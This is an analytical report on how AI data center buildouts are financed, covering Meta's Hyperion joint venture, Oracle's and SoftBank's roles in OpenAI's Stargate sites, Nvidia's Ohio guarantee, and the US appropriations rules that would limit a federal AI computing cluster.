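Meta's deal does not cover the chips. At Van Nieuwerburgh's prices, a 2 GW campus needs about $26 billion of buildings and power works, very close to Meta's figure, plus $56 billion of IT equipment. The deal therefore finances only about a third of the cost of a finished campus that size. Meta has to pay for the rest from its own cash or other borrowing.

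Meta began construction as the project's sole owner, then transferred the land and unfinished buildings to a joint venture named Beignet. Funds managed by the private-credit firm Blue Owl Capital own 80% of the venture, and Meta owns 20%. Beignet borrowed $27 billion in October 2025 to pay for construction. The bond manager PIMCO was one of the lenders, and BlackRock bought more than $3 billion of the bonds, according to Fortune's *Meta's 27 billion bet turns AI compute into Wall Street's hottest new investment* (2025). Once the campus opens, Meta will rent all of it, and the rent will repay the bondholders.

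Accounts differ on how much Blue Owl paid for its stake. Van Nieuwerburgh gives about $2.5 billion, and The Wall Street Journal's *Three AI Megadeals Are Breaking New Ground on Wall Street* gives about $3 billion. Meta's announcement says that the Blue Owl funds contributed about $7 billion in cash and that the venture paid Meta about $3 billion. It also says that debt would fund part of the capital Blue Owl raised, so the $7 billion probably includes borrowed money. The lower figures fit the rest of the deal better. The venture has $27 billion of debt and roughly $30 billion of assets, which leaves about $3 billion of equity, and Blue Owl's 80% share of that is about $2.4 billion.

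#### What Meta pays for the arrangement

The rating agency S&P rated the bonds A+, one notch below Meta itself, but they yield 6.58%, at least one percentage point more than Meta would probably have paid on its own ordinary bonds. One point on $27 billion is $270 million a year, and Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that the extra interest, which Meta will pay through its rent, will total more than $5 billion over the life of the debt.

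Later that month, Meta also sold $30 billion of ordinary bonds, which roughly doubled its debt. Van Nieuwerburgh thinks Meta accepted the higher rate to keep more borrowing off its balance sheet, where it might have hurt the company's credit rating and share price. Investors value Meta as a fast-growing software company, and such companies usually trade at a higher multiple of profits than owners of heavy infrastructure. He argues that preserving this valuation is worth far more than $5 billion. This is plausible but hard to check, because nobody can observe what Meta's shares would have been worth without the deal.

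#### The leases and the guarantee

Lenders to Meta's Hyperion data center campus wanted about 20 years of dependable rent, but Meta wanted to be able to leave because it does not know how much computing it will need in the 2030s. Leases for such large data centers usually last at least ten years, according to the property news site Bisnow. Hyperion instead has five successive four-year leases, running from 2029 to 2049, when the bonds mature. At each renewal date, Meta can give up one or more parts of the campus.

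On its own, Meta's right to leave would expose the bondholders to large losses after four years, so Meta also gave a residual value guarantee. If Meta leaves, the venture offers the empty part of the campus for sale, and Meta pays any shortfall between the sale price and a guaranteed minimum. In a hypothetical case where Meta left the whole campus in 2033, the guaranteed minimum was $20 billion, and the best offer was $14 billion, Meta would owe $6 billion.

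The payment is capped, though Meta did not give the amount in its announcement. The guarantee lasts for the first 16 years of operations. If the campus opens on schedule in 2029, the guarantee will end in 2045, the last of the four dates on which Meta could leave. After that, Meta owes rent until the bonds mature.

Meta also carries much of the construction risk. According to *Study*, a blog post by findvalue23 that draws on S&P's analysis, Meta must pay full rent from June 2029 even if the buildings are late, though it gradually gets credits back. Meta also covers any costs beyond 105% of the budget. On a $27 billion budget, the venture would bear the first $1.35 billion of an overrun and Meta would bear the rest.

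US accounting rules let Meta keep both the future leases and the guarantee off its balance sheet for now. Van Nieuwerburgh objects that one of the two is certain to cost the company money. This is slightly too strong, because Meta could leave and owe nothing if the campus sold for more than the guaranteed minimum. But Meta is most likely to leave when demand for computing has fallen, and a data center would probably not sell for much then.

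#### What a 10% fall in value does to the owners

The Hyperion venture has $27 billion of debt on $30 billion of assets, so it is about 90% debt-financed and its owners have $3 billion of equity. If the campus lost 5% of its value, the owners would lose half of that equity, and if it lost 10%, they would lose all of it.

The same fall would barely affect a company with less debt. At the end of 2025, debt made up 25% of Meta's own financing, with its shares counted at book value.

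| Debt as a share of assets | Owners' stake in $30 billion of assets | Stake after a 10% fall | Loss to owners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% (Meta's own balance sheet) | $22.5 billion | $19.5 billion | 13% |
| 75% (a typical data center loan) | $7.5 billion | $4.5 billion | 40% |
| 90% (Hyperion) | $3 billion | $0 | 100% |

At first this would be a loss on paper, because the venture does not have to sell and bondholders get their interest as long as Meta pays the rent. But if Meta left when a lease came up for renewal, Blue Owl's funds would lose up to $2.4 billion and Meta up to $0.6 billion on their stakes. Under its guarantee, Meta would also have to cover further losses, up to the cap. The bondholders would lose money only if those losses exceeded the cap or Meta could not pay.

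Hyperion's debt is therefore safer than 90% borrowing would normally suggest, but mostly because Meta has promised to absorb the losses. Investors who buy Beignet bonds still depend largely on Meta.

### The limits of borrowing

The large cloud companies could not keep doubling their borrowing forever, and in autumn 2026 a central bank and stock market investors questioned how much more the companies could borrow.

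On 26 November, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) described the financing of AI as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Hyperion is an example of the complexity and opacity. Financing is circular when companies in the same industry invest in and buy from one another. For example, a chip designer may own part of an AI developer, which rents computing from a cloud company, which buys the designer's chips. If the developer runs out of money, all three lose at once, and their lenders may too. The Bank is mainly concerned that these links make trouble in one part of the financial system more likely to spread to others.

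The Bank estimates that the hyperscalers' debts and off-balance-sheet commitments now exceed $4 trillion. Bloomberg's figure of $3 trillion leaves out existing debts and leases, which could account for much of the difference. The Bank expects AI companies to need still more outside money in 2027, and warns that their commitments could come under strain if investors started to expect less revenue from AI. It also thinks borrowing on this scale may be pushing up interest rates around the world, which would make debt more expensive for governments too.

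AI shares had already fallen several times that autumn. On 5 November the Nasdaq Composite, an American share index dominated by technology companies, dropped 5.5% in a day. Reuters reported that investors were worried about financing, about returns on AI spending, and about whether the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow data center construction. In the week before the Bank's report, companies in the index lost more than $4 trillion of market value, though prices then partly recovered. The Bank found that hedge funds had worsened the falls by reducing their borrowing, but that the effect on other markets was limited. It said that in a more severe shock, investors with losses on shares might also have to sell other assets, including government bonds.

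A fall in share price alone does not stop a hyperscaler from paying its debts. At the end of 2025, debt made up only 4% of Meta's financing, with its shares counted at market value. If the shares had fallen by a quarter, that figure would have risen to about 5%. A lower share price has a greater effect on raising new money, because after a 10% fall a company has to sell 11% more shares to raise the same amount. If the shares fell because shareholders doubted future AI revenue, the same doubts may lead lenders to ask for higher interest or stronger guarantees.

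Some investors bought data centers partly to spread their risks, which has become harder to do. Van Nieuwerburgh studied publicly traded American real estate investment trusts that own data centers. Their share prices used to move about half as much as the overall market and now move about as much. They have also become as sensitive to companies outside AI as to AI companies. A pension fund that holds technology shares and data centers may see both fall together.

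Yet the strongest companies can still borrow. Alphabet raised over $41 billion from bonds and shares in the same quarter that its free cash flow turned negative. Arun, an analyst of data center finance, had warned of a "maturity wall", a large volume of loans falling due at around the same time. PREA Quarterly (2026), a journal for property investors, reported in the summer that Arun had become less worried because long bonds such as Hyperion's had pushed repayment further into the future. Investors were treating that bond more like US government debt than like a bet on AI.

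Arun's other concerns remain, because a few tenants still support most of the debt and chips lose value faster than their leases run out. The ease of borrowing also depends on those tenants. If hyperscalers needed less computing, each could save money by moving work from the buildings it rents into the ones it owns, but this would leave the developers and their lenders with the empty buildings.

In March, Van Nieuwerburgh thought it "premature" to say that AI infrastructure poses systemic risk of the kind seen in past credit booms. High demand for computing could keep the data centers full, and the hyperscalers have a lot of capital to absorb losses. He wanted researchers to work out which conditions would make the risk systemic. In August, Fortune's opinion piece *The Fed doesn't know who's financing the 3 trillion AI boom* (2026) argued that the US central bank needs to understand private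 lending to AI much better, but that predicting another financial crisis "would be unwarranted".

The autumn declines fit that view because they did not spread far, but they were a mild test, since the hyperscalers kept paying rent and selling bonds. Van Nieuwerburgh himself expects investors to lose some of their money. He told Columbia Business School that investors in large buildouts often get overexcited and take on too much debt, and that "a bunch of these investments go bust", even when they fund something useful.

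## The Stargate venture and its funding

OpenAI needs data centers as large as Meta's or Alphabet's but has neither their profits nor their credit ratings, so other companies build and borrow on its behalf. Stargate is its name for many of these arrangements. In January 2025, OpenAI and its partners said they intended to invest $500 billion over four years. They have since signed contracts worth hundreds of billions of dollars, including leases on a campus in Ohio that alone could cost about $500 billion. Much less money has gone into data centers already running, and most of the financing depends on what OpenAI earns in later years.

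### The White House announcement

President Trump presented Stargate at the White House on 21 January 2025, together with Larry Ellison of Oracle, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Masayoshi Son of SoftBank, a Japanese technology investor. Fortune (2025) reported that Son said the investment would start at $100 billion, with a goal of $500 billion over four years. OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025) similarly describes a new company that "intends to invest $500 billion" and would begin spending the first $100 billion immediately. Both statements present the full $500 billion as a goal, and the four years end in January 2029.

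OpenAI named four initial shareholders (SoftBank, Oracle, the Abu Dhabi investment firm MGX and OpenAI) but did not say how much each would contribute. SoftBank took financial responsibility and OpenAI took operational responsibility, which presumably meant that SoftBank would find the money while OpenAI decided what to build and ran it. Masayoshi Son became chairman. Nvidia, Microsoft and the chip designer Arm joined as technology partners.

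The company leaders were announcing their own investment plans, not an appropriation by Congress, although the setting made Stargate look like a government programme. OpenAI did not mention public funding in its text.

### From one company to many contracts

By September 2025, the partners were using the name Stargate more loosely. SoftBank (2025) called it "OpenAI's overarching AI infrastructure platform" and announced five new American sites. These sites, the first campus at Abilene, Texas, and some projects with the cloud company CoreWeave brought planned capacity to nearly 7 GW, at a cost of more than $400 billion over three years.

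The same announcement called the January plan a "$500 billion, 10-gigawatt commitment", but OpenAI's January text had stated an intention and given no figure in gigawatts. SoftBank expected to "secure" the whole amount by the end of 2025. This can only have meant agreeing on sites and partners, since nobody could have spent that much in a year.

In January 2026, OpenAI (2026) also used the Stargate name for a partnership with SB Energy, a SoftBank subsidiary that builds power plants and data centers. But OpenAI did not mention Stargate in its August announcement of the Ohio campus, its largest, so it is unclear whether that campus counts towards the $500 billion.

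Each site has its own owner and financing. The table covers four of the largest sites and gives their capacity as the power available to computing equipment where the companies specify that figure.

| Site | Owner and builder | User | Who finances it | Planned capacity | Running in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | Crusoe | OpenAI, through Oracle | Crusoe for the buildings, Oracle for the equipment | About 1 GW | 824 MW |
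| Shackelford County, Texas | Probably an outside developer | OpenAI, through Oracle | The developer for the buildings, Oracle for the equipment | About 1 GW | None yet |
| Milam County, Texas | SB Energy | OpenAI | SB Energy, which has raised $1.8 billion from OpenAI, SoftBank and the investment firm Ares | 1.2 GW | None by June 2026 |
| Pike County, Ohio | SB Energy | OpenAI | SB Energy, which has not announced a construction loan | 8 GW | None before 2028 |

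The figure for Abilene is Epoch AI's estimate and amounts to about 7% of the capacity planned at the four sites. The $1.8 billion went into SB Energy as a company, so some of it may pay for other projects. SB Energy is also building a smaller campus near Austin for SoftBank's own use, according to Four Points News' *SEC filings show that SB Energy is constructing a data center* (2026).

At Abilene, the developer Crusoe owns the buildings, and Oracle fills them with computers and operates them for OpenAI. Oracle rarely builds or owns the data centers it uses, according to Briefly's *Oracle insists its $300B contract with OpenAI is on schedule*. This saves Oracle a lot of money upfront, but Oracle cannot install computers until someone else has finished the building and connected the power.

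### Oracle's $300 billion contract

Oracle's agreement with OpenAI is the largest known contract under the Stargate name. OpenAI will pay $300 billion for 4.5 GW of computing capacity over five years, starting in 2027, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI signs $300 billion cloud contract with Oracle, according to WSJ*. The deal made up about two-thirds of the $455 billion in future revenue Oracle then had under contract.

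Oracle would receive an average of $60 billion a year under the contract, or about $13 billion per gigawatt. In Epoch AI's model, a gigawatt of computing equipment costs its owner $8.5 billion a year in the standard case and about $13 billion if the equipment lasts only three years. If those costs apply to Oracle, the contract is quite profitable if the chips last five years and roughly breaks even if they last three. The newest chips cost more than the model assumes, so the actual margin may be smaller.

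#### How Oracle raised the money

Oracle has to buy most of the equipment before OpenAI pays to use it. It raised $18 billion in September 2025 and was reportedly in talks on another $38 billion for data centers in Texas and Wisconsin (GuruFocus, *Oracle secures $300B OpenAI deal boosting cloud backlog*). At the time, Oracle expected capital expenditure of $35 billion for its 2026 financial year, which ended in May, but it spent $55.7 billion (Stan, 2026, *Oracle spent $55.7B on data centres, plans to raise $40B more*). That total covers all of Oracle's customers.

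In February 2026, Oracle announced that it would raise up to $50 billion. Its shares rose when the market opened but closed lower. Roytburg (2026), in *Oracle said it was ‘highly confident in OpenAI’s ability to raise funds’*, attributed the reversal to Oracle's statement of confidence in OpenAI, which had reminded shareholders that the data centers were for OpenAI.

By October, Oracle was trying to reassure investors about its borrowing. It said it would raise no more than $20 billion of new money from the stock and bond markets between its 2027 and 2030 financial years, not counting refinancing. It raised almost all of that in early November, according to EconoTimes' *Oracle Says It Has Funding Secured for OpenAI Infrastructure Contract* (2026), by selling $9.9 billion of new shares at $116 each and $10 billion of notes.

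The notes pay between 7% and 8.65% a year, depending on when they fall due. At those rates, Oracle pays $700 million to $865 million a year on $10 billion. Meta's Hyperion bonds yielded 6.58%, which was already expensive for Meta. Interest rates may have changed in the year between the two sales, but the gap suggests that lenders consider Oracle considerably riskier than Meta.

#### What "fully funded" covers

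On 20 November, Oracle said that it had "secured all the funding we need" for the OpenAI contract, and that any media reports to the contrary would be wrong. It did not identify those reports. Oracle posted the statement a minute after the American stock market closed, and its shares rose by up to 3.3% in later trading, according to *Oracle says its OpenAI contract is fully funded after its $20bn raise* (Dina, 2026).

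Oracle's claim concerns its own share of the cost. Besides the $20 billion from November, Oracle is counting on credit from suppliers and advance payments from customers. Supplier credit is still debt, even though Oracle did not raise it in the bond market. Oracle also expects some customers to bring their own hardware. If OpenAI brought its own chips, for example, Oracle would need less money but OpenAI would need more.

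The plan also relies on Oracle's future income, a large part of which will come from OpenAI's payments. Oracle is aiming for more than $30 billion of free cash flow in its 2029 financial year, when it expects to start funding its own growth. Oracle may well have enough money to deliver the computers, but that does not mean OpenAI can pay for them.

Oracle's leases are a longer-term risk. By November 2025, Oracle had committed $248 billion to leases that had not yet started, nearly all for data centers and cloud capacity, according to a filing quoted by Oladimeji (2025). The leases last 15 to 19 years, while OpenAI's contract lasts five. If Oracle paid the rent evenly over 17 years, it would still owe about $175 billion after the first five. Some of the buildings may serve other customers, and OpenAI could renew, but Oracle owes the rent even if the buildings are empty.

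There have also been doubts about the schedule. In December 2025, Oracle denied reports of delays and told Reuters that every site it needed for the contract was on track. *Briefly* points out that this could be true even if Oracle had moved some projects from 2027 to 2028, because the contract allows time for delivery. By the November 2026 statement, Abilene was nearly complete, and Oracle expected the first racks of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips to arrive at Shackelford within weeks.

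### SoftBank's loans against OpenAI shares

SoftBank took on financial responsibility for Stargate but has not published how much it has put in overall. In January 2026 it invested $500 million in SB Energy, one-thousandth of Stargate's $500 billion headline figure. SoftBank has also invested in OpenAI, which can spend the money on computing, and has sought to borrow against its OpenAI shares.

In a loan of this type, the borrower keeps the shares but pledges them to the lender. The contract usually sets a maximum ratio of the loan to the value of the shares. Suppose SoftBank borrowed $10 billion against $40 billion of shares, a ratio of 25%, and the maximum was 40%. It would reach the limit if the shares fell to $25 billion, a drop of 37.5%. It would then have to repay part of the loan or pledge other assets, and if it could do neither, the lender could take the shares.

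Lenders prefer shares that have a daily market price and that they can sell quickly. OpenAI's valuation has instead come from funding rounds. In February 2026, investors valued the company at $730 billion, not counting the new money they were putting in, according to The Information's *Oracle* page. Such a valuation can be months out of date, and a lender that seized a large block of shares might have trouble selling it near that price, especially if OpenAI was already in difficulty.

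SoftBank would probably need cash most if OpenAI's prospects worsened, because its OpenAI shares would lose value, lenders could demand repayment, and SB Energy's main tenant would become less reliable. Borrowing against the shares lets SoftBank invest more in OpenAI, but it makes the whole group more dependent on one company.

### The Ohio campus

In August 2026, OpenAI agreed to lease a campus in Pike County, Ohio, from SB Energy for 20 years. The site is a former uranium enrichment plant and the land around it, some of which belongs to the federal government. SB Energy plans at least 10 GW of new power generation there, enough for 8 GW of computing equipment after cooling and other losses. OpenAI expects the first 800 MW in 2028 and construction to continue until 2032 (OpenAI, 2026).

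SB Energy will build, own and operate the campus. Deutscher (2026) reported in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy* that it plans to spend $33 billion on a power plant and $4.2 billion on transmission lines. OpenAI has not published a price for the rest, but it can be roughly estimated. NVIDIA's *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence* puts the company's own sales at $150–200 billion for each generation of equipment in the first 4.25 GW. The full 8 GW would therefore need $280–380 billion of equipment. Buildings and power works would add about $125 billion at Van Nieuwerburgh's prices. With the power plant and transmission lines, the total comes to roughly $440–540 billion, about as much as the whole Stargate plan of January 2025.

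#### What happened to the $250 billion

In late July, The Wall Street Journal reported that Nvidia was discussing a guarantee of about $250 billion to help OpenAI lease the site. *Nvidia in talks with OpenAI to guarantee $322b financing for data centre* (The Straits Times, 2026), whose headline gives the guarantee in Singapore dollars, put the cost of the whole project at over US$500 billion. *Nvidia in talks to guarantee $250bn of OpenAI data centre debt* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the talks also covered $350 billion of financing for chips.

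Nvidia was considering a backstop for the $250 billion that some reports, such as SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia could reportedly backstop $250B loan for new OpenAI data center campus* (2026), described as a loan. Nvidia would have promised to cover losses if OpenAI could not pay, but other investors would have had to lend the money.

The $250 billion guarantee did not go ahead, but on 17 August Nvidia signed a smaller one, worth up to $105 billion and covering the first 4.25 GW. This guarantee should make it easier to borrow, but SB Energy does not appear to have announced the construction loans, and OpenAI said on the day of the signing that development still depended on financing, permits and environmental reviews.

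#### How Nvidia's guarantee works

The Ohio agreement is a residual value guarantee. Meta, the tenant at Hyperion, gave a similar guarantee on the value of the buildings there, but the guarantor in Ohio is the company that will sell the chips.

According to Dina (2026), in *Nvidia's $105bn Ohio guarantee covers buildings, not OpenAI*, Nvidia's filing requires it to pay only if OpenAI defaults on a lease or becomes insolvent. SB Energy must first try to find another tenant at the same rent and, if it cannot, try to sell. Nvidia then covers the remaining shortfall, up to the cap.

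OpenAI has agreed to repay anything that Nvidia pays out. This gives Nvidia limited protection, because Nvidia pays only after OpenAI has defaulted on its rent or become insolvent. By then, OpenAI may be unable to repay billions of dollars.

Accounts differ on what the guarantee covers. Dina describes it as covering the buildings but not OpenAI's rent. Nvidia says its support includes "defined portions of lease and power payments" as well as a residual value commitment. The $105 billion cap fits Nvidia's broader description better, because at Van Nieuwerburgh's prices the buildings and power works for 4.25 GW of equipment would cost only about $66 billion. Higher local costs could also explain part of the gap.

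The guarantee takes effect in stages as buildings open between 2028 and 2030, and Nvidia's exposure falls as OpenAI pays. Nvidia has an option to cover the other half of the campus later. If it declines, OpenAI must find another guarantor, according to SiliconANGLE. Very few companies could guarantee that much, so the second half of the campus is much less certain than the first.

#### The landlord

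SB Energy has never run a data center. Latitude Media's *Under the hood of SB Energy's IPO filing* reports that its operating assets in June 2026 were about 2.2 GW of solar power and batteries. In the first half of the year it lost $3.21 billion on revenue of $138.7 million, according to Reuters' *SoftBank-backed SB Energy files for U.S. IPO as AI turbocharges infrastructure demand* (2026).

SB Energy filed in September to go public, but it later considered waiting until December or 2027, according to The Information's *SB Energy Considers Waiting Until December or Later for an IPO*. A delay could also hold up a $1.5 billion investment from Nvidia. Nvidia announced in August that it would invest the money "now", but the prospectus describes a purchase at the listing price, which will not exist until SB Energy lists.

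OpenAI is SB Energy's main customer and one of its owners. It invested $500 million in January and also holds warrants, which are rights to buy shares later at a set price. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s SB Energy Warrants Are Valued at $5.5 Billion* reports that some of the warrants become usable when SB Energy lists its shares, and others only if the company reaches certain market values. If SB Energy does well, OpenAI's gains on its stake will offset some of the rent it pays the company. SB Energy has also agreed to buy at least $50 million of OpenAI's software and services by 2028.

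### How much of the $500 billion exists

The sums connected with Stargate measure different things, and some of them overlap.

| Stage | Amount | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Announced in January 2025 | $500 billion | Investment the partners intended to make over four years |
| Planned in September 2025 | Over $400 billion | Expected investment over three years in nearly 7 GW of sites |
| Contracted with Oracle | $300 billion | OpenAI's payments for computing over five years from 2027 |
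| Guaranteed by Nvidia | Up to $105 billion | The most Nvidia could have to pay in Ohio |
| Raised by Oracle | At least $38 billion | Money from September 2025 and November 2026, for the whole company |
| Spent by Oracle | $55.7 billion | Data centers for all customers in the year to May 2026 |
| Running at Abilene | $30–40 billion | Estimated cost of the capacity in use |

Adding these figures would count some computers several times. Oracle raises money from investors, spends it on chips for Abilene and then charges OpenAI for using them. Nvidia's guarantee adds no money unless OpenAI defaults.

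The $500 billion announced in January was for investment in new infrastructure, so the right comparison is with what the partners have spent on Stargate sites, but nobody publishes that total. People most often compare it with OpenAI's $300 billion contract with Oracle, which is what OpenAI will pay to rent computing and includes Oracle's electricity and profit.

At the prices that Epoch AI and Van Nieuwerburgh estimate, the 824 MW of computing equipment in use at Abilene and the buildings around it would cost about $30–40 billion, or 6–8% of $500 billion. Total spending on Stargate is higher because Oracle and the developers have also spent money on unfinished sites. Oracle's capital expenditure is not an exact measure of the rest, because it includes work for other customers and leaves out buildings that developers own.

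By early December 2026, nearly half of the four years had passed. Investment at an even pace would have reached about $235 billion, enough for almost 6 GW of finished campuses at Van Nieuwerburgh's prices. Large building programmes usually start slowly, so falling behind that pace does not mean the plan has failed, but the partners would have to spend far faster in 2027 and 2028. The Ohio campus will contribute little by January 2029, when only its first phase should be open.

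### Why everything depends on OpenAI's revenue

OpenAI plans to pay for the Ohio campus from revenue, cash flow and money it raises from investors, and it has to pay Oracle from the same sources. When the Oracle contract became public, OpenAI had annual revenue of about $10 billion and did not expect a profit until 2029, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI bets $300 billion on Oracle contract to power artificial intelligence expansion*. Oracle's average annual bill will be six times that revenue. OpenAI earns much more now than in 2025, but it must also pay salaries, other cloud contracts and, from 2028, the Ohio rent.

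Investors could cover a shortfall for some time. At the February 2026 valuation of $730 billion, OpenAI could raise $60 billion, a year of payments to Oracle, by selling new shares equal to about 8% of the company. If its valuation halved, raising the same amount would take about 14%. Investors base the valuation largely on what they expect OpenAI to earn, so disappointing revenue would both reduce its cash from customers and make new money more expensive to raise.

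The Ohio campus would later add to OpenAI's costs, reaching $68 billion a year when finished, including the chips, at Epoch AI's standard rate of $8.5 billion a year per gigawatt of computing equipment. The Oracle contract should end around when the campus is complete, so OpenAI may not have to pay for both in full for long. When the contract ends, OpenAI would need to renew it or manage without that capacity.

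Critics also worry that some of the demand is artificial. Hong (2026) raised this concern in *OpenAI data center deal with Nvidia comes in $145 billion lower* about the Ohio deal, in which Nvidia supports a project that must use its chips. Nvidia is a major investor in both SB Energy and OpenAI, so some of its money could come back as sales. Nvidia denies that this is circular financing, saying that OpenAI will pay the lease. It compares the guarantee to its long-term orders for memory and other parts, and says that fast-growing AI developers have plenty of customers but lack the credit history to secure sites on their own.

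Nvidia's answer is reasonable as long as the money for OpenAI's lease payments comes from its customers. If OpenAI pays with Nvidia's and SoftBank's investments, the payments are much weaker evidence of demand for AI. OpenAI expects to use both sources and has not said how much will come from each, so outsiders will find it difficult to tell the two apart.

OpenAI has some protection against delays in Ohio because it pays only for capacity that is ready to use. SB Energy and its lenders carry more of the risk during construction. Once the buildings open, everyone involved relies on OpenAI to keep paying, unless another tenant replaces it. Nvidia argues that many other companies could use the site, since its chips run almost any AI model. That would help if OpenAI lost customers to a competitor, which would then need more computing, but much less if demand for AI fell across the industry,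 because other developers would also be trying to fill empty data centers.

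## How public appropriations pay for computing

A federal agency cannot order a computer until Congress has provided money for it, and it often needs the full price before it signs the contract. A company can promise to pay in 2030 out of revenue it hopes to have by then. This difference is manageable for a $600 million supercomputer, but a $100 billion cluster would cost about twice the Department of Energy's annual appropriation. The Genesis Mission, the federal AI programme most often compared to the Manhattan Project, is far smaller than that. It depends mostly on money agencies are taking from their own budgets and on computing that companies have promised to donate.

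### From request to installation

The US Constitution allows money to leave the Treasury only under an appropriation made by law. Congress usually begins with an authorization act, which sets up a programme and often names a yearly sum but provides no money. The appropriation comes in a separate law and gives the agency *budget authority*, the legal power to commit federal money. When the agency signs a contract, it creates an *obligation*, which binds the government to pay. The cash that later leaves the Treasury is an *outlay*.

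For a hypothetical $600 million supercomputer that takes three years to deliver, the accounts might look like this:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget authority | $600 million | – | – |
| Obligations | $600 million | – | – |
| Outlays | $100 million | $300 million | $200 million |

The government pays gradually, as a company would, but Congress has to approve the full sum in the first year.

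Agencies start preparing a budget request about 18 months before the fiscal year begins on 1 October. The president's request for fiscal year 2027 reached Congress on 3 April 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Energy and Water Development* (2026), and the House Appropriations Committee approved its version of the Energy Department's budget less than three weeks later. Congress had not passed the department's budget by early December, two months into the fiscal year, so an official who proposed a new computer in spring 2025 would still have no money to buy it.

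Buying and building take longer still. In 2018, the national laboratories asked for bids on the generation of machines that includes Frontier. The Energy Department announced the Frontier contract in 2019, and the machine became the world's top-ranked supercomputer in 2022. Much of that time went into developing new chips, so Congress was not the main cause of the wait. But the performance of the leading AI supercomputer rises about fortyfold in four years at the growth rates Pilz and colleagues measured.

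Congress also monitors spending after it appropriates the money. Under the Department of Energy's *General Provisions* for 2027, the department would have to notify both appropriations committees three business days before it awarded any contract or grant of $10 million or more. A contract for three of Nvidia's newest racks, at about $4 million each, would require notice.

### Money that expires

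Most appropriations have a deadline. An agency has to commit annual money by the end of the fiscal year, and title 31 of the US Code (section 1502) requires it to use the money for a genuine need of that year. For five years after that, it can still use the money to pay bills under contracts it has already signed. Agencies can commit multi-year money to new contracts for longer, and Congress gives some programmes "no-year" money, which has no deadline.

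One account can mix these types. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) proposes $590 million for the International Trade Administration in its draft bill for commerce, justice and science, of which $102 million would remain available until September 2028. Congress often allows more time for large purchases. A budget law passed in July 2025 gave the agency that maintains American nuclear weapons $3.9 billion to use through fiscal year 2029, including $115 million for AI.

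Congress can take back any money an agency has not yet committed, even if the agency has a later deadline for committing it. The same 2025 law cancelled all the uncommitted money from the Inflation Reduction Act, the 2022 climate and energy law. For 2027, the White House asked Congress to cancel another $15.2 billion of Energy Department money from the 2021 infrastructure law. A chip supplier therefore has little reason to rely on money that an agency expects to spend later, but is protected by a signed contract with budget authority already behind it.

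### Promises an agency cannot make

The Antideficiency Act (31 U.S.C. § 1341) bars federal officials from spending or committing more than Congress has appropriated, and from signing a contract before the appropriation exists unless another law allows it. An official who breaks the rule can lose their job, and one who does so knowingly and willfully can face a fine and up to two years in prison. Prosecutions are practically unknown, but agencies must report violations to the president and Congress.

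One exception is section 3903 of title 41, which lets civilian agencies sign contracts for up to five years if they have enough money for the first year and for the cost of cancelling the rest. If the cancellation cost could exceed $10 million, the agency must notify Congress and wait 30 days.

Recent energy and water appropriations acts have also restricted the Energy Department, allowing its energy and science programmes to sign a multi-year contract only if the department funds it fully at the start or the contract makes later payments depend on future appropriations. The second option costs less up front, but if Congress stops paying, the supplier may be left with a half-finished order and no buyer.

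The White House's Office of Management and Budget also says in Circular A-11, its manual for preparing budgets, that agencies should request the full cost of a major asset, or of a "useful segment" that would work even if Congress never funded the rest. This is meant to stop an agency from starting a project cheaply and then leaving Congress with a half-built facility it can hardly refuse to finish.

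The circular treats a long lease much like a purchase if, for example, the lease covers more than 75% of the property's useful life, or the present value of the rent (what the future payments are worth today) is more than 90% of the property's value. The agency then needs budget authority for that whole present value in the first year, even though it will pay the rent over decades.

This rule also has a sound purpose, because without it agencies could disguise expensive purchases as modest annual rents. But the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, has found that agencies sign shorter leases to pass the test and then pay more over time than if they had bought the building.

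### A hypothetical $100 billion cluster

Suppose the Energy Department wanted a $100 billion campus. At Van Nieuwerburgh's prices, it would draw about 2.4 GW and include $68 billion of computing equipment and $32 billion of buildings and power works. Suppose also that the equipment arrives in three equal yearly batches, and that a developer owns the campus and rents it to the department for 20 years at $2.5 billion a year.

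| Contract | What a company could do | What the department would need |
|---|---|---|
| Computing equipment | Order all of it and pay about $23 billion a year | $68 billion of budget authority, or about $32 billion under a multi-year contract |
| Buildings and power works | Sign a 20-year lease and pay $2.5 billion a year | About $33 billion of budget authority in the first year |
| Electricity | Agree to buy it for 20 years at about $1.2 billion a year | A contract of no more than 10 years under the general federal law on utilities |

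The $32 billion for equipment assumes a cancellation fee of 20% of the price of any undelivered chips. The department would then need $22.7 billion for the first batch and a $9.1 billion reserve that it would use only if Congress cancelled the other two. A supplier that could easily sell the chips to someone else might accept a lower fee, but one that had to build factories or reserve scarce memory would probably ask for more.

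The figure for the buildings is the present value of the rent, discounted at 4.5%. It is slightly more than the property costs to build, so the lease would fail the 90% test. A private landlord might well charge more than $2.5 billion, which would raise the figure.

The department would need about $65 billion in the first year under the multi-year contract, or just over $100 billion if it had to fund all the equipment at the start. Congress gave the whole department $49.1 billion in fiscal year 2026, more than half of it for nuclear weapons and related programmes, according to the Congressional Research Service. The subcommittee that writes the energy and water bill works within a fixed total, so it could not pay for the cluster without a much larger allocation, even if it cancelled everything else.

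Power could be just as hard to arrange. A company that builds a new power plant often wants a customer committed for 15 or 20 years because its lenders want one, so a 10-year contract might not be enough. The Pentagon has separate authority to buy energy for up to 30 years, which is one reason a military cluster might be easier to supply with power.

Dividing the project into useful segments would help. The department could fund ten halls at about $10 billion each, and each could run AI models even if Congress funded no others. AI clusters suit this approach better than aircraft carriers do. But the supplier would have no firm order beyond the current hall, and the department might have to wait behind companies that had ordered several years of chips. The department would also have to pay for a large grid connection before it knew whether it could use all the power.

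A federal agency could not copy Meta's Hyperion deal without a special law, because to guarantee a building's future value it would need budget authority for the most it might have to pay. Oracle's position would be even harder to copy, because its leases run far longer than its contract with OpenAI. A federal agency could have signed very little of the hyperscalers' $3 trillion in commitments before Congress provided the money.

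Most of these limits bind agencies but not Congress, which can change them in any appropriations act. Congress can pass *advance appropriations*, which provide money for future years, as it did in the 2021 infrastructure law. It can grant *contract authority*, which lets an agency sign contracts before it receives the cash, as the federal highway programme does. It has also given the Navy special permission to buy several submarines under one contract. A national AI project would need something similar, and its supporters would have to persuade Congress to commit money that later lawmakers could not easily redirect.

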